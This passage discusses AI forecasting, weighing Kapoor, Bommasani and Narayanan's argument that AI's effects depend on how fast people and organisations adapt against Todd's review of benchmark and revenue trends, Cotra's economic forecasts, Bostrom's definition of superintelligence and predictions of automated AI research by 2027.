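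Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan raise a different objection in their essay on responses to AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Todd's review partly supports them, since AI had progressed unexpectedly fast on benchmarks but had no large effect on economic output or employment by October 2026. AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecasters predicted, which fits the essay's view less well.

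If they are right, forecasts like Cotra's, which date a transformation of the economy, could be much too early even if they predict the machines correctly. Definitions of superintelligence like Bostrom's avoid this problem, because a machine can surpass people before anyone uses it. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research without producing superintelligence. In that case, the forecasts for 2027 could be right about automated researchers and still be little help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive.
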